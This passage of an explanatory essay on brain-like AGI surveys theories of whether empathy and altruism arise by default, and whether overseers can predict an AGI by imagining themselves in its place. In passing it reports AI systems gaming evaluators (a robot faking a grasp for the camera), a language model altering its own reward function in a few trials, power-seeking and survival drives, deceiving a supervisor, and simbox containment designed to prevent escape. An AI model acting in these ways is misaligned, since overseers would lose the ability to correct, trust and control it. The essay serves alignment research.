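| Another's hug | 0.1875 | 0.625 | 0.8125 |
| Own hug | 0.281 | 0.719 | 1 |
| Another's hug | 0.141 | 0.719 | 0.859 |

Each of the learner's own hugs restores some of the spillover, but never all of it. After n corrections, someone else's hug is worth 0.25 × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹, or about 0.02 after ten. Meanwhile, w₂ approaches 1 as the learner discovers that a hug's value depends on who gets it.

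The spillover takes longer to disappear when the two situations look more alike. If "it is me" had a strength of only 0.5, the spillover would eventually shrink by about 8 per cent a round instead of 25. If the reward model had no information about who was getting the hug, the spillover would never disappear. The value of every hug would swing between one third and two thirds, and the learner would permanently misjudge the value of its own hugs. Byrnes has considered whether the brain might keep this information out of its reward model, and he doubts that it could.

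Real brains are far more complicated, and the speed of the decay depends on the learning rate chosen here. But as long as a learner can tell the cases apart and keeps learning from both, its prediction errors will push the value it assigns to someone else's hug towards the reward it actually gets from that hug.

### What could stop the decay

Byrnes first raised this objection in 2023, in the comments on Millidge's essay, using chocolate as the example. He added that adults do have empathy, so something must preserve it. Millidge replied that often nothing preserves it. He thinks people generally lose a lot of empathy with age and get used to sights they see often. Byrnes had suggested that people who stop wincing at punches may have learned to direct their attention elsewhere. Millidge thought it more likely that their reaction had simply faded, because people also get used to other people's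 joy, which they would have no reason to avoid.

A half-corrected mistake cannot explain the empathy that remains. As Byrnes says, people submit to torture and turn their lives upside down because of empathy, and what is left of such a mistake seems much too weak to cause that.

Wincing at another person's injury may survive learning more easily than a motive to help them. Suppose a flash in the corner of the eye comes before a blow to the stomach 2 per cent of the time. Tensing at every flash means about fifty false alarms for each real blow, but Byrnes considers this worthwhile because tensing has almost no downside. He expects the brain to learn very little from each false alarm. People might therefore go on wincing at other people's injuries without any circuit designed for the purpose. A rat that goes hungry to spare another rat gives up much more, and one of Millidge's readers argued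 that a learning algorithm should remove such a harmful mistake.

The decay would stop if the learner did not update after other people's hugs, which is how Byrnes explains lasting concern for absent friends. In the calculation, w₁ would then stay at 0.5, because the learner's own hugs would no longer produce any error. But an ordinary learning rule has no exception for experiences that concern someone else, so evolution or a programmer would have to add one, along with a way to recognise those experiences. A learner that stopped changing any of its values after infancy would not need the exception, but it would also keep all its other infant mistakes.

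A reader of Sotala's essay suggested that people might come to value their shared feelings for their own sake and so keep them. Byrnes answered with the example of a man who loves being frightened by the film *Alien* but finds it less frightening by the eighth viewing, however much he wants the fear back. Wanting to keep a reaction does not stop the brain from learning that nothing follows it.

w₁ would also stop decaying before it reached zero if other people's welfare predicted one's own. Suppose that people who have just had a hug are nicer to the learner, so the learner gains 0.4 on average. Then w₁ settles at 0.4 without any special circuit. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* proposed that something like this could happen in a very social species whose members, especially the young, can rarely look after themselves.

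Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, defended a related view in the same discussion. He argued that hurting others is seldom in anyone's selfish interest in well-run societies, and that people turn this lesson into a moral principle they keep even if circumstances change. He does not think this makes humans naturally good, since they would learn a different morality in a different environment.

Byrnes does not believe that useful habits turn into principles by themselves. He learned as a child that he must not drive, but started driving without a second thought when he was old enough. People also learn to use bookmarks and avoid tight shoes without coming to see either as a moral matter. Barnett answered that people moralise the behaviour that others teach them to see in moral terms, perhaps because this makes their promises more credible. Byrnes thinks such teaching works because of the drive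 he now calls Approval Reward.

An experiment gives the environmental explanation some support. USC Dornsife's *How the Brain Learns to Care* (2025) describes a study by the psychologist Leor Hackel and colleagues, who showed people characters going through everyday highs and lows. Participants came to care more about a character whose joy had become linked to rewards for themselves, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This is evidence that learned concern does not always disappear promptly.

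But the participants already had human social instincts. Byrnes's theory also predicts that people will start treating someone as a friend if they associate that person with good things, and an inherited drive could then make the friend's happiness rewarding. Experiments on artificial agents can avoid this difficulty because the experimenters know which drives the agents started with.

Even if the environmental explanation is correct, the mechanism it describes does not produce empathic concern. The learner is like the driver who stopped only for the colleague's tool. If people stop being nicer after hugs, the 0.4 will decay as the original 0.5 did. An AGI that had become much more powerful than the people around it might gain very little from their welfare.

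Byrnes's own solution is a dedicated circuit, which he presented in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and published as a revised preprint in May 2026. In a discussion of the 2024 version, he explains how it could work with a smile:

1. People learn from their own experience that smiling goes with pleasure, so their world models connect the two concepts.
2. A predictor learns to respond to the concept of pleasure. It learns only while a person is paying attention to their own bodily feelings.
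3. When someone else comes into view, inherited detectors briefly turn attention away from those feelings. The other person's smile can now activate the concept of pleasure, and the predictor responds.
4. The predictor is not learning at that moment, so the response does not fade.

The steering subsystem now has a signal that someone else seems pleased, which is what Sympathy Reward needs.

In 2023, Millidge similarly suggested that the brain might pass the error signal to a region that checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then returns the appropriate reward. Byrnes asked how the region would do this. On this version of Millidge's view, the spillover is raw material from which evolution built more complex social emotions. This is plausible, but it would mean that lasting concern doesn't come by default. Developers who copied the cortex and its learning rules without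 the extra circuit would get the spillover only temporarily.

Byrnes calls his circuit speculative, and a reader questioned whether thinking "she's happy" has enough in common with feeling happy for the circuit to work. If the reader is right, Byrnes will need another explanation of human compassion. Millidge's theory would have the same problem, because it depends on the same overlap.

Millidge agrees with critics that strong optimisation would eliminate the effect, and he does not offer the effect as a complete way to make AGI safe. He hopes designers can use it as a "natural hook" and train the machine to extend it. They would also have to limit how hard the machine optimises, for example by penalising it for departing too far from human behaviour. One critic thought this might be at least as difficult as the original problem.

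### Sotala's missing component

Even if the spillover lasted, it could attach to the wrong thing. The learner in the calculation values another person's hug because it likes hugs itself, and would value it even if that person hated hugs. Another of Millidge's readers pointed out that a taste for chocolate would probably spread as "it is good for me to eat chocolate", which creates competition when chocolate is scarce.

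In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Sotala proposes that people have a drive to see those they care about get what they want, in the way they want it. One of his friends collected ball-jointed dolls. He has no particular interest in them, but he enjoys the thought of her having them because he mentally simulates her enjoying them. If she lost interest, he would want to know so that he could stop telling her about new ones.

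He thinks people need such simulations just to deal with each other. Two people carrying a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can tell what the other would agree to. If one is a despot and the other a servant, the servant takes the end with the longer walk. Even if they hate each other, the servant has to simulate the despot to avoid punishment, and the despot has to simulate the servant to predict what the servant will do. Kindness uses the same simulation, plus a component that makes the other person's satisfaction valuable in itself.

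Sotala accepts that evolution gave people complicated rules about when to feel kindness and when to feel envy or fear, but he thinks the core of kindness is much simpler. An AI must also simulate people well to follow their instructions, so ordinary progress in AI could produce most of what kindness needs. Designers could then leave out envy and the urge to betray.

In the comments, Byrnes replied that the extra component is the hard part. He argued that an AGI that knew a lot about people would also have a clear concept of not killing everyone. One could equally say that it needed only one more component to value that, but nobody would think the problem was nearly solved. Sotala answered that simulating preferences seems a simpler and more natural target than any specific concept. He pointed out that training large enough networks on enough text had produced a surprisingly good command of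 language. Some combination of architecture and reward might similarly produce kindness, he suggested, but he did not know which.

Byrnes objected that people could find a representation of human preferences somewhere in a network and still not know what reward function to write. He also used one of Sotala's own examples against him. Sotala says that infants already show a desire to fulfil other people's wishes. But infants know very little about the world, and Byrnes thought that even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably represented human preferences much better than toddlers do. If infants have this desire despite knowing so little, a machine's unkindness is not due to a lack of understanding.

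The despot and the servant raise the same difficulty. Each has all the machinery for simulating the other, but this doesn't make either of them kind. Sharing most of the human architecture is little reassurance if an AGI lacks the innate drives that determine how the rest is used.

Sotala's drive might also have different effects in a very powerful machine. One reader noted that such a machine could fulfil people's preferences by altering them until they were easy to satisfy, or preserve today's preferences forever. A weak AI with either tendency would look just like a kind one. Sotala agreed that true kindness has to respect people's wish to keep developing, and he hoped that the kindest person one could imagine would remain kind if given enormous power. He also worried that an AI might adopt the preferences of one person or a small group and ignore everyone else's.

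### Simulation without concern

Byrnes, Millidge and Sotala all accept that a mind can simulate others without caring about them. In the hug calculation, the learner still has a single concept of hugging after w₁ has fallen almost to 0. It can recognise another person's hug, call it by the same word and use its own experience to predict what will happen. Byrnes says that this *empathetic simulation*, in which a mind works out another's reactions by simulating its own in the same situation, happens by default and can serve any motive.

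Millidge likewise expects any sufficiently capable world model to learn to represent other minds, because this greatly improves its predictions. His example of simulation without concern is AIXI, a theoretical agent that can look up the exact value of any situation. It has no learned reward model that could mistake another's distress for its own, so it could simulate a person perfectly and feel nothing about causing them distress.

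In the discussion of Byrnes's reply, the researcher Jan Kulveit suggested that simulating people activates some of the same machinery as having their feelings, and so leads to similar feelings. Byrnes answered that the brain can tell whether the reason for a feeling applies to the case at hand. A sociopath who sees someone punch Ahmed might briefly think of being punched, then realise that no pain is coming and carry on. A commenter described imagining an opponent's dismay after a sudden comeback in a strategy game, and chuckling. Simulating the dismay more accurately would not make the commenter share it.

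Sotala's missing component is therefore close to what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, which also attaches value to the result of a simulation. But Sotala's drive responds to what people want, whereas Sympathy Reward responds to how they seem to feel. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem can detect signals such as pleasure or fear, but not the content of someone's wishes. The difference matters when, for example, a climber is cold and miserable but still wants to reach the summit. Sympathy Reward alone would favour carrying the climber down, while Sotala's drive would favour helping with the climb.

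Sotala and Byrnes also disagree about where the component will come from. Sotala hopes training will produce it as AI systems get better at pleasing people, while Byrnes expects programmers will have to put it in the reward function.

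## Two views that give innate social drives a smaller part

Millidge and Sotala look for the source of kindness in the mechanisms people use to understand one another. Jacob Cannell, who has written about brain-inspired AI since at least 2010, instead thinks people learn most of their values from experience and that an AGI raised on human culture would learn similar ones. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who founded the research programme shard theory, also trace values mainly to learning. Jeff Hawkins reaches a reassuring conclusion for a different reason, arguing that dangerous motives come from older parts of the brain, which his project does not copy.

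### Social skill as a search for control

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell argues that a learning system depends on what it optimises for, its architecture, and the experience it learns from. He expects the first two to be much the same in any highly intelligent system, so most of the differences between such systems would come from experience. He expects an AGI to be "familiar and anthropomorphic" because it will learn human languages and absorb human knowledge.

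The goal he expects intelligent systems to share is *empowerment*, or control over one's own future. Formally, it is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens next, which measures how far the agent's choices determine the outcome. In the simplest case, each action has one certain result and the agent can bring about N different results. Its empowerment in bits is then:

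E = log₂ N

Someone who can walk into any of eight rooms has 3 bits. If a guard locks all but two, 1 bit is left. A dead person has none, so a learner with this drive would avoid death as soon as it understood what death was, even without an inherited fear of it.

Cannell thinks empowerment explains a good deal of social behaviour. Once children can predict other people, they learn to influence them, because other people control much of what happens next. On this account, people want status because it brings influence. If the person with eight rooms can also get a colleague to do any of four jobs, there are 8 × 4 = 32 possible results, or 5 bits instead of 3. But the extra 2 bits are the same whether the colleague helps out of affection or fear, so someone driven by empowerment alone could learn social skills without becoming kind.

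In a long exchange with Byrnes, Cannell explained other social emotions in terms of a few components. He described revenge as planning while angry, guilt as regret in someone who cares about others, and generosity as a form of altruism. He accepts that anger and altruism have some inherited circuitry, but thinks revenge needs no circuitry of its own.

Byrnes objected that people seek revenge because they crave it, sometimes when it will wreck everything else they want, and not because they have worked out that it is useful. He also thinks such feelings suit life in small bands of hunter-gatherers too well to be a coincidence. This is a good argument against deriving revenge from empowerment, but a weaker one against deriving it from inherited anger, as Cannell proposed. Byrnes was open to the idea that one circuit underlies revenge, pride and pleasure in an enemy's suffering, but leaned against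 it because he thinks the brainstem has many separate social reactions, including one to eye contact. Still, he allowed that the two or three most important circuits might reproduce most of human social life, with another 500 adding details.

Byrnes thinks people often want power because they want status, rather than the reverse. Cannell answered that empowerment also explains why people enjoy unfamiliar games and quickly learn the value of money. Empowerment explains less well why someone would want the admiration of a stranger who can do nothing for them.

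Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether a learner needs an inherited interest in people. Byrnes puts this interest in category A, and Marblestone, in his essay for Asterisk, likewise thinks the steering subsystem directs human attention to faces and voices. Cannell replied that speech dominates what babies hear, so any competent learner will build a model of it. He thinks an inherited detector might speed this up but isn't necessary. If he is right, category A is smaller than Byrnes supposes, but that would not make the machine any kinder.

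### How much altruism needs from its designers

Cannell and Byrnes mostly agree on the main safety question. Cannell thinks a machine driven only by empowerment would be powerful and unsafe, and that designers could build one without any altruism. He wants them to add altruism, and regrets that some researchers don't seem to care about doing so.

Learning would supply much of what the altruism component needs. A machine that deals with people must model what they want, so designers would only have to connect that model to the machine's own goals. The difficulty is finding it among billions of artificial neurons when nobody can say in advance where it will form. This is the soy sauce problem again, and Cannell suggests that evolution solved it through *correlation-guided proxy matching*:

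1. An older part of the brain contains a crude inherited detector for something important.
2. The cortex learns a better representation of the same thing.
3. Because the two tend to be active together, the crude detector can find its learned counterpart and connect to it.
4. The inherited circuit then benefits as the learned representation improves.

The match has to happen early in life and in surroundings roughly like those the species evolved in. In imprinting, for example, it goes wrong when a hatchling attaches itself to the wrong animal.

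Cannell thinks copying all the brain's crude signs of other people's welfare would be complicated, so he proposes a shortcut that evolution never had. Engineers could train some agents in a simulation, find the part of their networks that represents what others want, trim it, and install it in later agents as the crude detector. This might require little handwritten code, but it would need tools that reliably identify the right part of a network, as would Byrnes's plan for Sympathy Reward.

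The component also needs the right strength. Suppose a machine can gain 1 bit of control by locking up a colleague who has 3 bits, leaving the colleague with none. If the machine gives the colleague's control a weight of w, the value of locking the door is:

1 − 3w

Any weight above one third will stop the machine from locking the door. If it later becomes able to gain 6 bits by doing so, the weight must be above 2. Cannell expects a machine to begin with selfish empowerment and shift to altruism as it matures, and he admits that this balance is tricky. He told Byrnes that the altruism system is probably more fragile than the rest of the learner and may be hard to scale up.

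In the calculation, the machine values the colleague's control rather than the colleague's happiness. Cannell favours something like this because control is useful for almost any goal a person might have, and may be easier to specify than human values. He concedes that such an AGI might keep people alive and wealthy without caring much about their pain. Its calculation would include no penalty for hurting the colleague in ways that left all the colleague's options open. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward could have the opposite fault, making people feel good while taking away their choices.

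The two men disagree about how many inherited parts human altruism has and how hard it would be to build a substitute, but neither expects a machine to become altruistic just by growing up among people.

### Raising agents in simulated worlds

Cannell wants to find the right design by testing many of them in *simboxes*, closed simulated worlds where agents grow up without knowing that their world is simulated. The first could be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones might look like Minecraft, and eventually like a complete fantasy world with magic instead of technology. Agents could show their inventiveness by working out how the magic operates, without learning about computers or conceiving of a simulation to escape from.

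Cannell would have panels of people watch the agents and score how they treated one another. The judges would rely partly on the human ability to read motives, but they could also inspect the agents' thoughts. The scores would never reach the agents, so the agents could not learn to perform for the panel. He would also keep out religions that promise a reward after death for good behaviour, since an agent that believed in one might act kindly out of self-interest.

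In the final test, one agent would become powerful enough to decide the fate of its world. It could resurrect and empower all the others at the cost of its own life, or rule forever without them. The experimenters could then show the losers several finished worlds and ask which they would rather live in.

Byrnes doubted that kindness learned this way would carry over to humans. Agents might learn to recognise one another by rough cues, and nobody could say in advance whether they would treat a human as a friend, an outsider or something their social instincts did not apply to. He pointed out that people's social instincts sometimes extend to animals, but not when people run factory farms. Cannell expected realistic simulated humans to solve the problem, and said that people readily see minds even in inanimate objects. Factory farming is a problem for this answer, because someone can know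 that a pig has a mind and still not care what happens to it.

The precautions also limit what people can learn from the tests. Cannell says that a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE would pose almost no risk, because what a mind can do depends on what it knows. An agent kept equally ignorant never faces the choices that modern knowledge would give it. He hopes to measure how altruism changes as agents become more capable and then extrapolate, but the measurements would not cover the case that matters most.

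If Cannell is right about how values form, people could predict a good deal about such a machine by imagining themselves in its place. He expects its long-term goals to fall mostly within the wide range of human ones, and its biases to resemble human biases. Byrnes replied that the human range includes someone trying to set a record for sitting in ice water, but that a machine with a new drive could still have goals outside it, such as filling the universe with solar cells, which probably none of the 100 billion people who have ever lived has wanted. Cannell thinks it would be very hard to make a powerful AGI reliably pursue any chosen goal, and he expects most failed attempts to produce a machine that simply seeks power.

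An observer would recognise that motive too. Byrnes noticed that Cannell compares AGI to people who single-mindedly pursue power. Byrnes himself worries about those who expect an AGI to find honour compelling. So even on Cannell's view, it would be safer to predict an AGI's behaviour by imagining an ambitious person than a kind one, at least until someone had shown that the altruism component worked.

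### Shard theory

Shard theory began as a series of posts in 2022. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page lists several from July and "The shard theory of human values" from September. The host of the podcast AXRP (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, said the theory focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

A *shard* is a learned influence on behaviour that becomes active in particular situations. When a small child drinks juice and finds it rewarding, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the drink. Later, when the child sees juice, the resulting "juice shard" favours plans that end in drinking it. Other shards favour other plans, and the child's behaviour depends on how their influences combine. Competition between shards might also explain why adults sometimes fail to do what they know they ought to.

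Shard theory's founders argue, as Byrnes does, that no inherited circuit could refer directly to a learned idea such as death, and Byrnes thinks they took much of this argument from him. In a comment on *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, Byrnes says that shard theorists use "values" for what he would call desires. His examples are his liking for a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani. He says he could name 5,000 other things he likes, and that nobody thinks he has a gene for each.

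Byrnes does object to shard theory's description of the inherited reward circuitry as "crude". He guesses that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. Thousands of lines could easily include drives behind sympathy and pride. One of the theory's authors also accepted a reader's summary in which evolution adds nudges towards things like friendship to a general learning algorithm. If friendship needs its own nudge, shard theory is compatible with much of what Byrnes says about social instincts.

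Miller thought shard theory came too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. The influence of genes on people's values tends to grow between childhood and adulthood, but he thought the theory implied that it should shrink. Pope answered that he expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, and that the theory was about how they do so. Byrnes wasn't surprised that genetic influence grows. A sheltered child may have drives that would make authoritarian politics appealing, but she can't adopt those politics until she hears about them. Heritability is therefore a poor test between the views, since a few general drives or many specific ones could produce it.

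Cooperation is a harder case. A reader suggested that people stay cooperative because they live among others of similar power who hold them to account. A defender of shard theory replied that power matters less than the reinforcement that approval and disapproval trigger in the brain, and that engineers could give an AI suitable reinforcement too. On Byrnes's account, however, a frown has this effect only because of Approval Reward. Engineers who tried to replace that drive by rewarding cooperative behaviour might reward deception instead. The reader cited a robot that learned to place its gripper in front of the camera so that it seemed to be holding an object.

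In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that rewarding an agent does not necessarily make it want reward. An agent that wanted reward above all would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Turner later clarified that the essay is about "model-free" methods, which adjust behaviour without planning through a world model. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to plan, so the argument does not automatically apply to it.

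Turner defends the claim again on his website, TurnTrout, in an essay that discusses language models from 2025. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that AIs would be like people, who come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Language models, however, read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so that training can strengthen thoughts about it. A brain-like AGI that learned from scratch would be more like a person in this respect.

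Like a person, a machine made of shards would have habits that depend on the situation and desires that conflict, rather than one score to maximise. Its particular desires would depend on what had rewarded it and in what order. Someone who imagined being in its place would rely on desires formed by a different history, so a record of its training should be a better guide.

### Hawkins and the cortex without goals

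Hawkins divides the brain much as Byrnes does. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he writes that the neocortex learns a model of the world that "by itself has no goals or values". He attributes greed, self-preservation and other troublesome motives to what he calls the old brain, "an ignorant brute" that largely controls the body. Hawkins is trying to reverse-engineer the neocortex and leave out the old brain. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes paraphrases him as saying that such a neocortex would be no more dangerous than a map lying on a table, but admits this may be a bit mean.

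Byrnes credits Hawkins with helping him reach the two-part view, and with thinking seriously about where his own research might lead. He also agrees that a cortex alone would have no goals, but objects that nobody plans to build only a cortex. An AGI without goals would be as useless as the game-playing program MuZero without a reward. Developers would have to attach some kind of steering system to get work out of it, and the safety of the whole machine would depend on that system. According to Byrnes, Hawkins expects future AGIs to have a steering system but gives little thought to its design.

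Hawkins could answer that developers should attach a steering system without greed or a survival instinct. This would remove some human dangers, but the AI would probably still come to want to survive, because surviving would help it get other things it wants (instrumental convergence). Cannell and Byrnes agree that even people are not born afraid of death and learn to avoid it largely for the sake of other things they want.

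Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins identifies "us" with the intelligent model in the neocortex, which imagines a better future that the old brain threatens to ruin. But a model with no goals could not prefer one future to another. Byrnes thinks Hawkins attributes the motives people are proud of, such as wanting to understand the universe, to the cortex, and those they would rather not have, such as hunger and lust, to the brainstem. If all these motives depend on the steering subsystem, a copy of the cortex alone would lack the admirable ones too.

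A cortex on its own would not want anything. Someone who imagined being one would probably imagine feeling bored or trapped and wanting to get out, but might still guess correctly which patterns the cortex would notice. Once developers attached a steering system, the machine would have wants, and the person would need to know what the steering system rewarded to predict those wants.

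## How people predict other minds by simulation, and whether that could work on an AGI

People predict one another every day by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and an overseer could try the same method on an AGI. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about how the method works, and one of their explanations suggests that it could work even on a machine with very different drives.

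Philosophers call the ability to work out what others think and want *mindreading*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who knows this can guess why he has just gone out and where to find him.

### Two accounts of mindreading

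According to *theory-theory*, people predict other minds by applying general knowledge of how minds work. This knowledge might include the rule that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. Most people have never put the rule into words. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, compares it to grammar, since speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks.

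Supporters of theory-theory disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Some think people inherit it in a specialised mental module. Others, such as the psychologist Alison Gopnik, think children work it out by collecting evidence and revising their ideas, much as scientists do (*Folk Psychology as a Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). If Gopnik is right, adults might be able to learn a theory of another kind of mind in the same way.

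The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a rival account, *simulation theory*, in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed another version in 1989. They argued that people need little general knowledge about minds to predict others, because they can use their own mind as a model. Stich and Nichols, who doubted this, explained it with an analogy in *Folk Psychology* (1992). An engineer can predict how a new plane will fly by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by testing a model of the plane in a wind tunnel. The wind tunnel test requires only enough theory to know which features of the plane to copy.

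A chess player who predicted an opponent's next move by simulation would do roughly the following:

1. The player works out what the opponent believes about the position and wants from it.
2. The player feeds these beliefs and desires into their own decision-making system as *pretend inputs*.
3. The system runs "off-line", which means that it reaches a decision but doesn't move any muscles.
4. The player expects the opponent to make the move that the system chose.

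The player can do all this without wanting the opponent to win.

Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a kind of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer will depend on what he knows about physics. He saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Goldman replied that another person, unlike a bridge, has the same kind of mind as the pretender. In a passage that Davies quotes, he says that a simulation can be accurate without a theory if the process driving it is relevantly similar to the process in the other mind and both start from relevantly similar states.

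Experiments have not settled the argument. In one well-known test, children watch a puppet put his chocolate in a box and leave, and then his mother moves it to a cupboard. Asked where he will look for it, five-year-olds say the box, but children of three or four tend to say the cupboard. Theory-theorists think the older children have acquired a better theory of belief, while simulation theorists think they have become better at pretending. Davies found that both sides could explain the results. Most researchers now think people use both methods, but they don't know in what proportion.

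### What a simulator has to share

Goldman's condition about the decision process is harder to meet than his condition about beliefs and desires. A simulator can pretend to have different beliefs and desires, but must already have the decision process in order to run it.

A brain-like AGI would, by definition, learn and plan much as people do. If its desires are only inputs to that process, people may still be able to simulate it despite its unusual drives. Suppose its designers reward it for inventing better solar cells. An overseer could pretend to want a better solar cell more than anything else, and then ask what to do next. They would probably think of getting a laboratory, raising money and making sure nobody stopped the work. A machine with the same goal might well reach the same conclusions, even though no human has ever had its drive.

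To simulate the AGI, the overseer would have to imagine having its desires as well as being in its situation. Someone who asks what they would do if they woke up in a data centre is still using their own desires. Gordon similarly said that predicting other people requires adjusting for the relevant differences between them and oneself.

The overseer also can't learn by simulation what the machine wants. Heal argued that simulation works only for reasoning, where one thought makes sense in light of others. To predict how an unfamiliar drug will make someone feel, one has to know what the drug does, and imagining having taken it won't help. Similarly, to find out which events a programmer chose to reward, the overseer would have to read the code for the reward function. They would also need to know something about the machine's experience, which turns its drives into particular desires.

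### Drives that react to the simulation

A pretend desire may not replace the simulator's own desires, however. In Gordon's original example, he imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks what he would do. He pretends to hear the footsteps, but he doesn't have to pretend that an intruder would be awful. That reaction is "unpretended", as he puts it, and becomes part of the simulation automatically. This is useful when he is predicting himself, but it would mislead him about someone who didn't mind intruders.

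Byrnes's account of Approval Reward, the drive that makes people care what others think of them, suggests that this could be a serious problem, though the argument here is an inference from that account. In *6 reasons*, he describes the human reward function as a kind of mind-reader. If it reacts to a person's own private plans, it may also react to plans they imagine only to predict what someone else will do.

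Suppose the overseer is pretending to be the solar-cell machine and thinks of lying to a supervisor to get more time in the laboratory. Most people find the thought of deceiving someone who trusts them a little shameful. If the overseer's own steering subsystem rates the thought as bad, the overseer may drop it and think of asking the supervisor for permission instead. They would then predict that the machine will ask for permission, but this only shows what they would prefer to do themselves.

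They couldn't prevent this just by deciding not to feel shame. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, an image of getting caught and feeling ashamed pops into his head without his choosing it. He also thinks Approval Reward is so central to most people's lives that they find its absence hard to imagine.

On this view, drives are inputs to the process that chooses between plans and also part of that process. An AGI without Approval Reward would use the same learning algorithms as a person but choose plans by a partly different process, so Goldman's first condition would hold only in part.

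Some philosophers have raised related doubts without discussing AI. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, who defend simulation theory, hold that imagined decisions are not isolated from a person's real beliefs and desires. In *Without pretense*, Tooming questions whether pretend desires are a separate kind of mental state from real ones.

People can also fail to simulate themselves. Psychologists have found that people who are given a coffee mug demand more money for it than people without one think it is worth. When asked beforehand what price they would want, people guess too low. According to the encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory*, critics thought simulation theory could not explain this mistake, because the person predicting and the person selling have the same brain and the situation is easy to understand. Defenders replied that people's current state limits how well they can imagine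 being in a different one. If this is right, a person's real attitudes can distort a simulation even when the imagined change is as small as owning a mug. But theory-theorists explain the mistake differently, by saying that people hold a false theory about how they value things.

Some people take a well-paid job so that they can give more money to charity. Byrnes says that most people who hear about this plan assume it's a lie and that the person really wants the money and status. He thinks they expect the first step of any long plan to bring social approval, and suspect a hidden motive when they can't see where the approval comes from. This is only his impression, but if it is accurate, people attribute a desire for approval to others even when this leads them to misjudge another human.

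However, an overseer who imagines a machine lying may feel much less shame than if they were planning to lie themselves, because Approval Reward depends on how other people see oneself and the overseer knows the lie is the machine's. The drive could even help someone simulate a devious mind. For example, a security expert whose colleagues admire devious ideas has a social reason to think like a thief, and may enjoy it. So a person's drives need not distort every simulation, and how much they distort one may depend on the person's training and the people around them.

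### Yudkowsky's warning

Yudkowsky has long argued that putting oneself in an AI's place is a mistake. In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), he says that people understand something as complicated as another brain only by making their own brain imitate it, which he calls "empathic inference". It works because the only minds our ancestors had to predict in detail were much like their own. He argues that it fails for minds that have emotions we have never felt, or that lack emotions we would feel. He compares this to trying to see as an alien from a universe with four spatial dimensions would, which people couldn't do even if someone described the alien to them, because they can't rearrange their visual cortex to match.

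He illustrates the mistake with old science-fiction pictures of aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive, and this seemed to them a fact about the women that any creature would notice. They had not worked out what an alien would find attractive.

To explain this habit, Gordon (2025) proposes in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* that when people interpret someone else's behaviour, their brains start with the facts, attractions and dangers that guide their own. The brain changes these only when it finds a reason to, such as a failed prediction. Gordon compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and then records the differences. The method is efficient because the differences are usually small, as they were in the close-knit groups where people lived for most of human history. Gordon says that interpreting people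 from very distant cultures requires extensive corrections. Interpreting an AGI without social instincts would presumably require more.

Yudkowsky's warning applies most strongly to machines that do not work like brains. *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) describes a machine that chooses whichever action should lead to the most paperclips. It has nothing like happiness, even when it makes a paperclip, so a person who imagined enjoying paperclips would be imagining the wrong kind of mind. A brain-like AGI, by contrast, would have a learned reward model and would find some thoughts more appealing than others. A person might therefore simulate its reasoning fairly accurately, even if the warning still applied to its motives.

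A reader of *Humans in Funny Suits* commented that it's easier to imagine a human without a familiar feature than a human with an extra one. If so, an AGI without guilt should be easier to imagine than one with a drive to invent solar cells. The discussion was about the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who are supposed to be ruled by logic, and another reader replied that the show's writers had only managed to create characters who behave like humans and then complain that this isn't logical.

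The argument about Approval Reward suggests the opposite. A person can take on a new goal for the length of a simulation, as a chess player does. They can also easily say that a machine has no guilt, but their own guilt can still affect which plans they think of. Both difficulties could be real. Someone might correctly describe a machine without guilt and still fail to think of what it would do.

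In the LessWrong wiki entry *Empathic Inference*, joaolkf repeats Yudkowsky's warning with an exception. The entry says that people can't judge an AI's behaviour by imagining themselves in its place, because AI will not have humanlike motivations unless someone explicitly programs them in. Byrnes is interested in programming some of them in. He thinks human experience would then be a useful but incomplete guide to the result. He finds the effects of Sympathy Reward tricky to predict, those of Approval Reward harder, and the two together harder still.

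His own honesty shows why sharing a drive with an AGI might not be enough to predict it. In an imaginary debate with himself in *Notes on technical alignment*, a pessimist argues that the image of getting caught comes to mind only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could detect, so the image might never arise. An optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom will expose them. If the pessimist is right, someone who used their own feelings about lying to predict a much more powerful machine would be wrong, even if the machine had exactly the same drive.

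### Predicting without simulation

An overseer might avoid these problems by predicting the machine without simulating it. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky says that empathy is a human way of predicting other minds, but not the only possible one. An AI could model a person as it would model anything else, and run that model separately from its own thoughts. He is much less hopeful about people doing the same, because he thinks scientists would need lifetimes to understand a physical system as complex as a brain but unlike our own. An AI might therefore predict its overseers far better than they could predict it.

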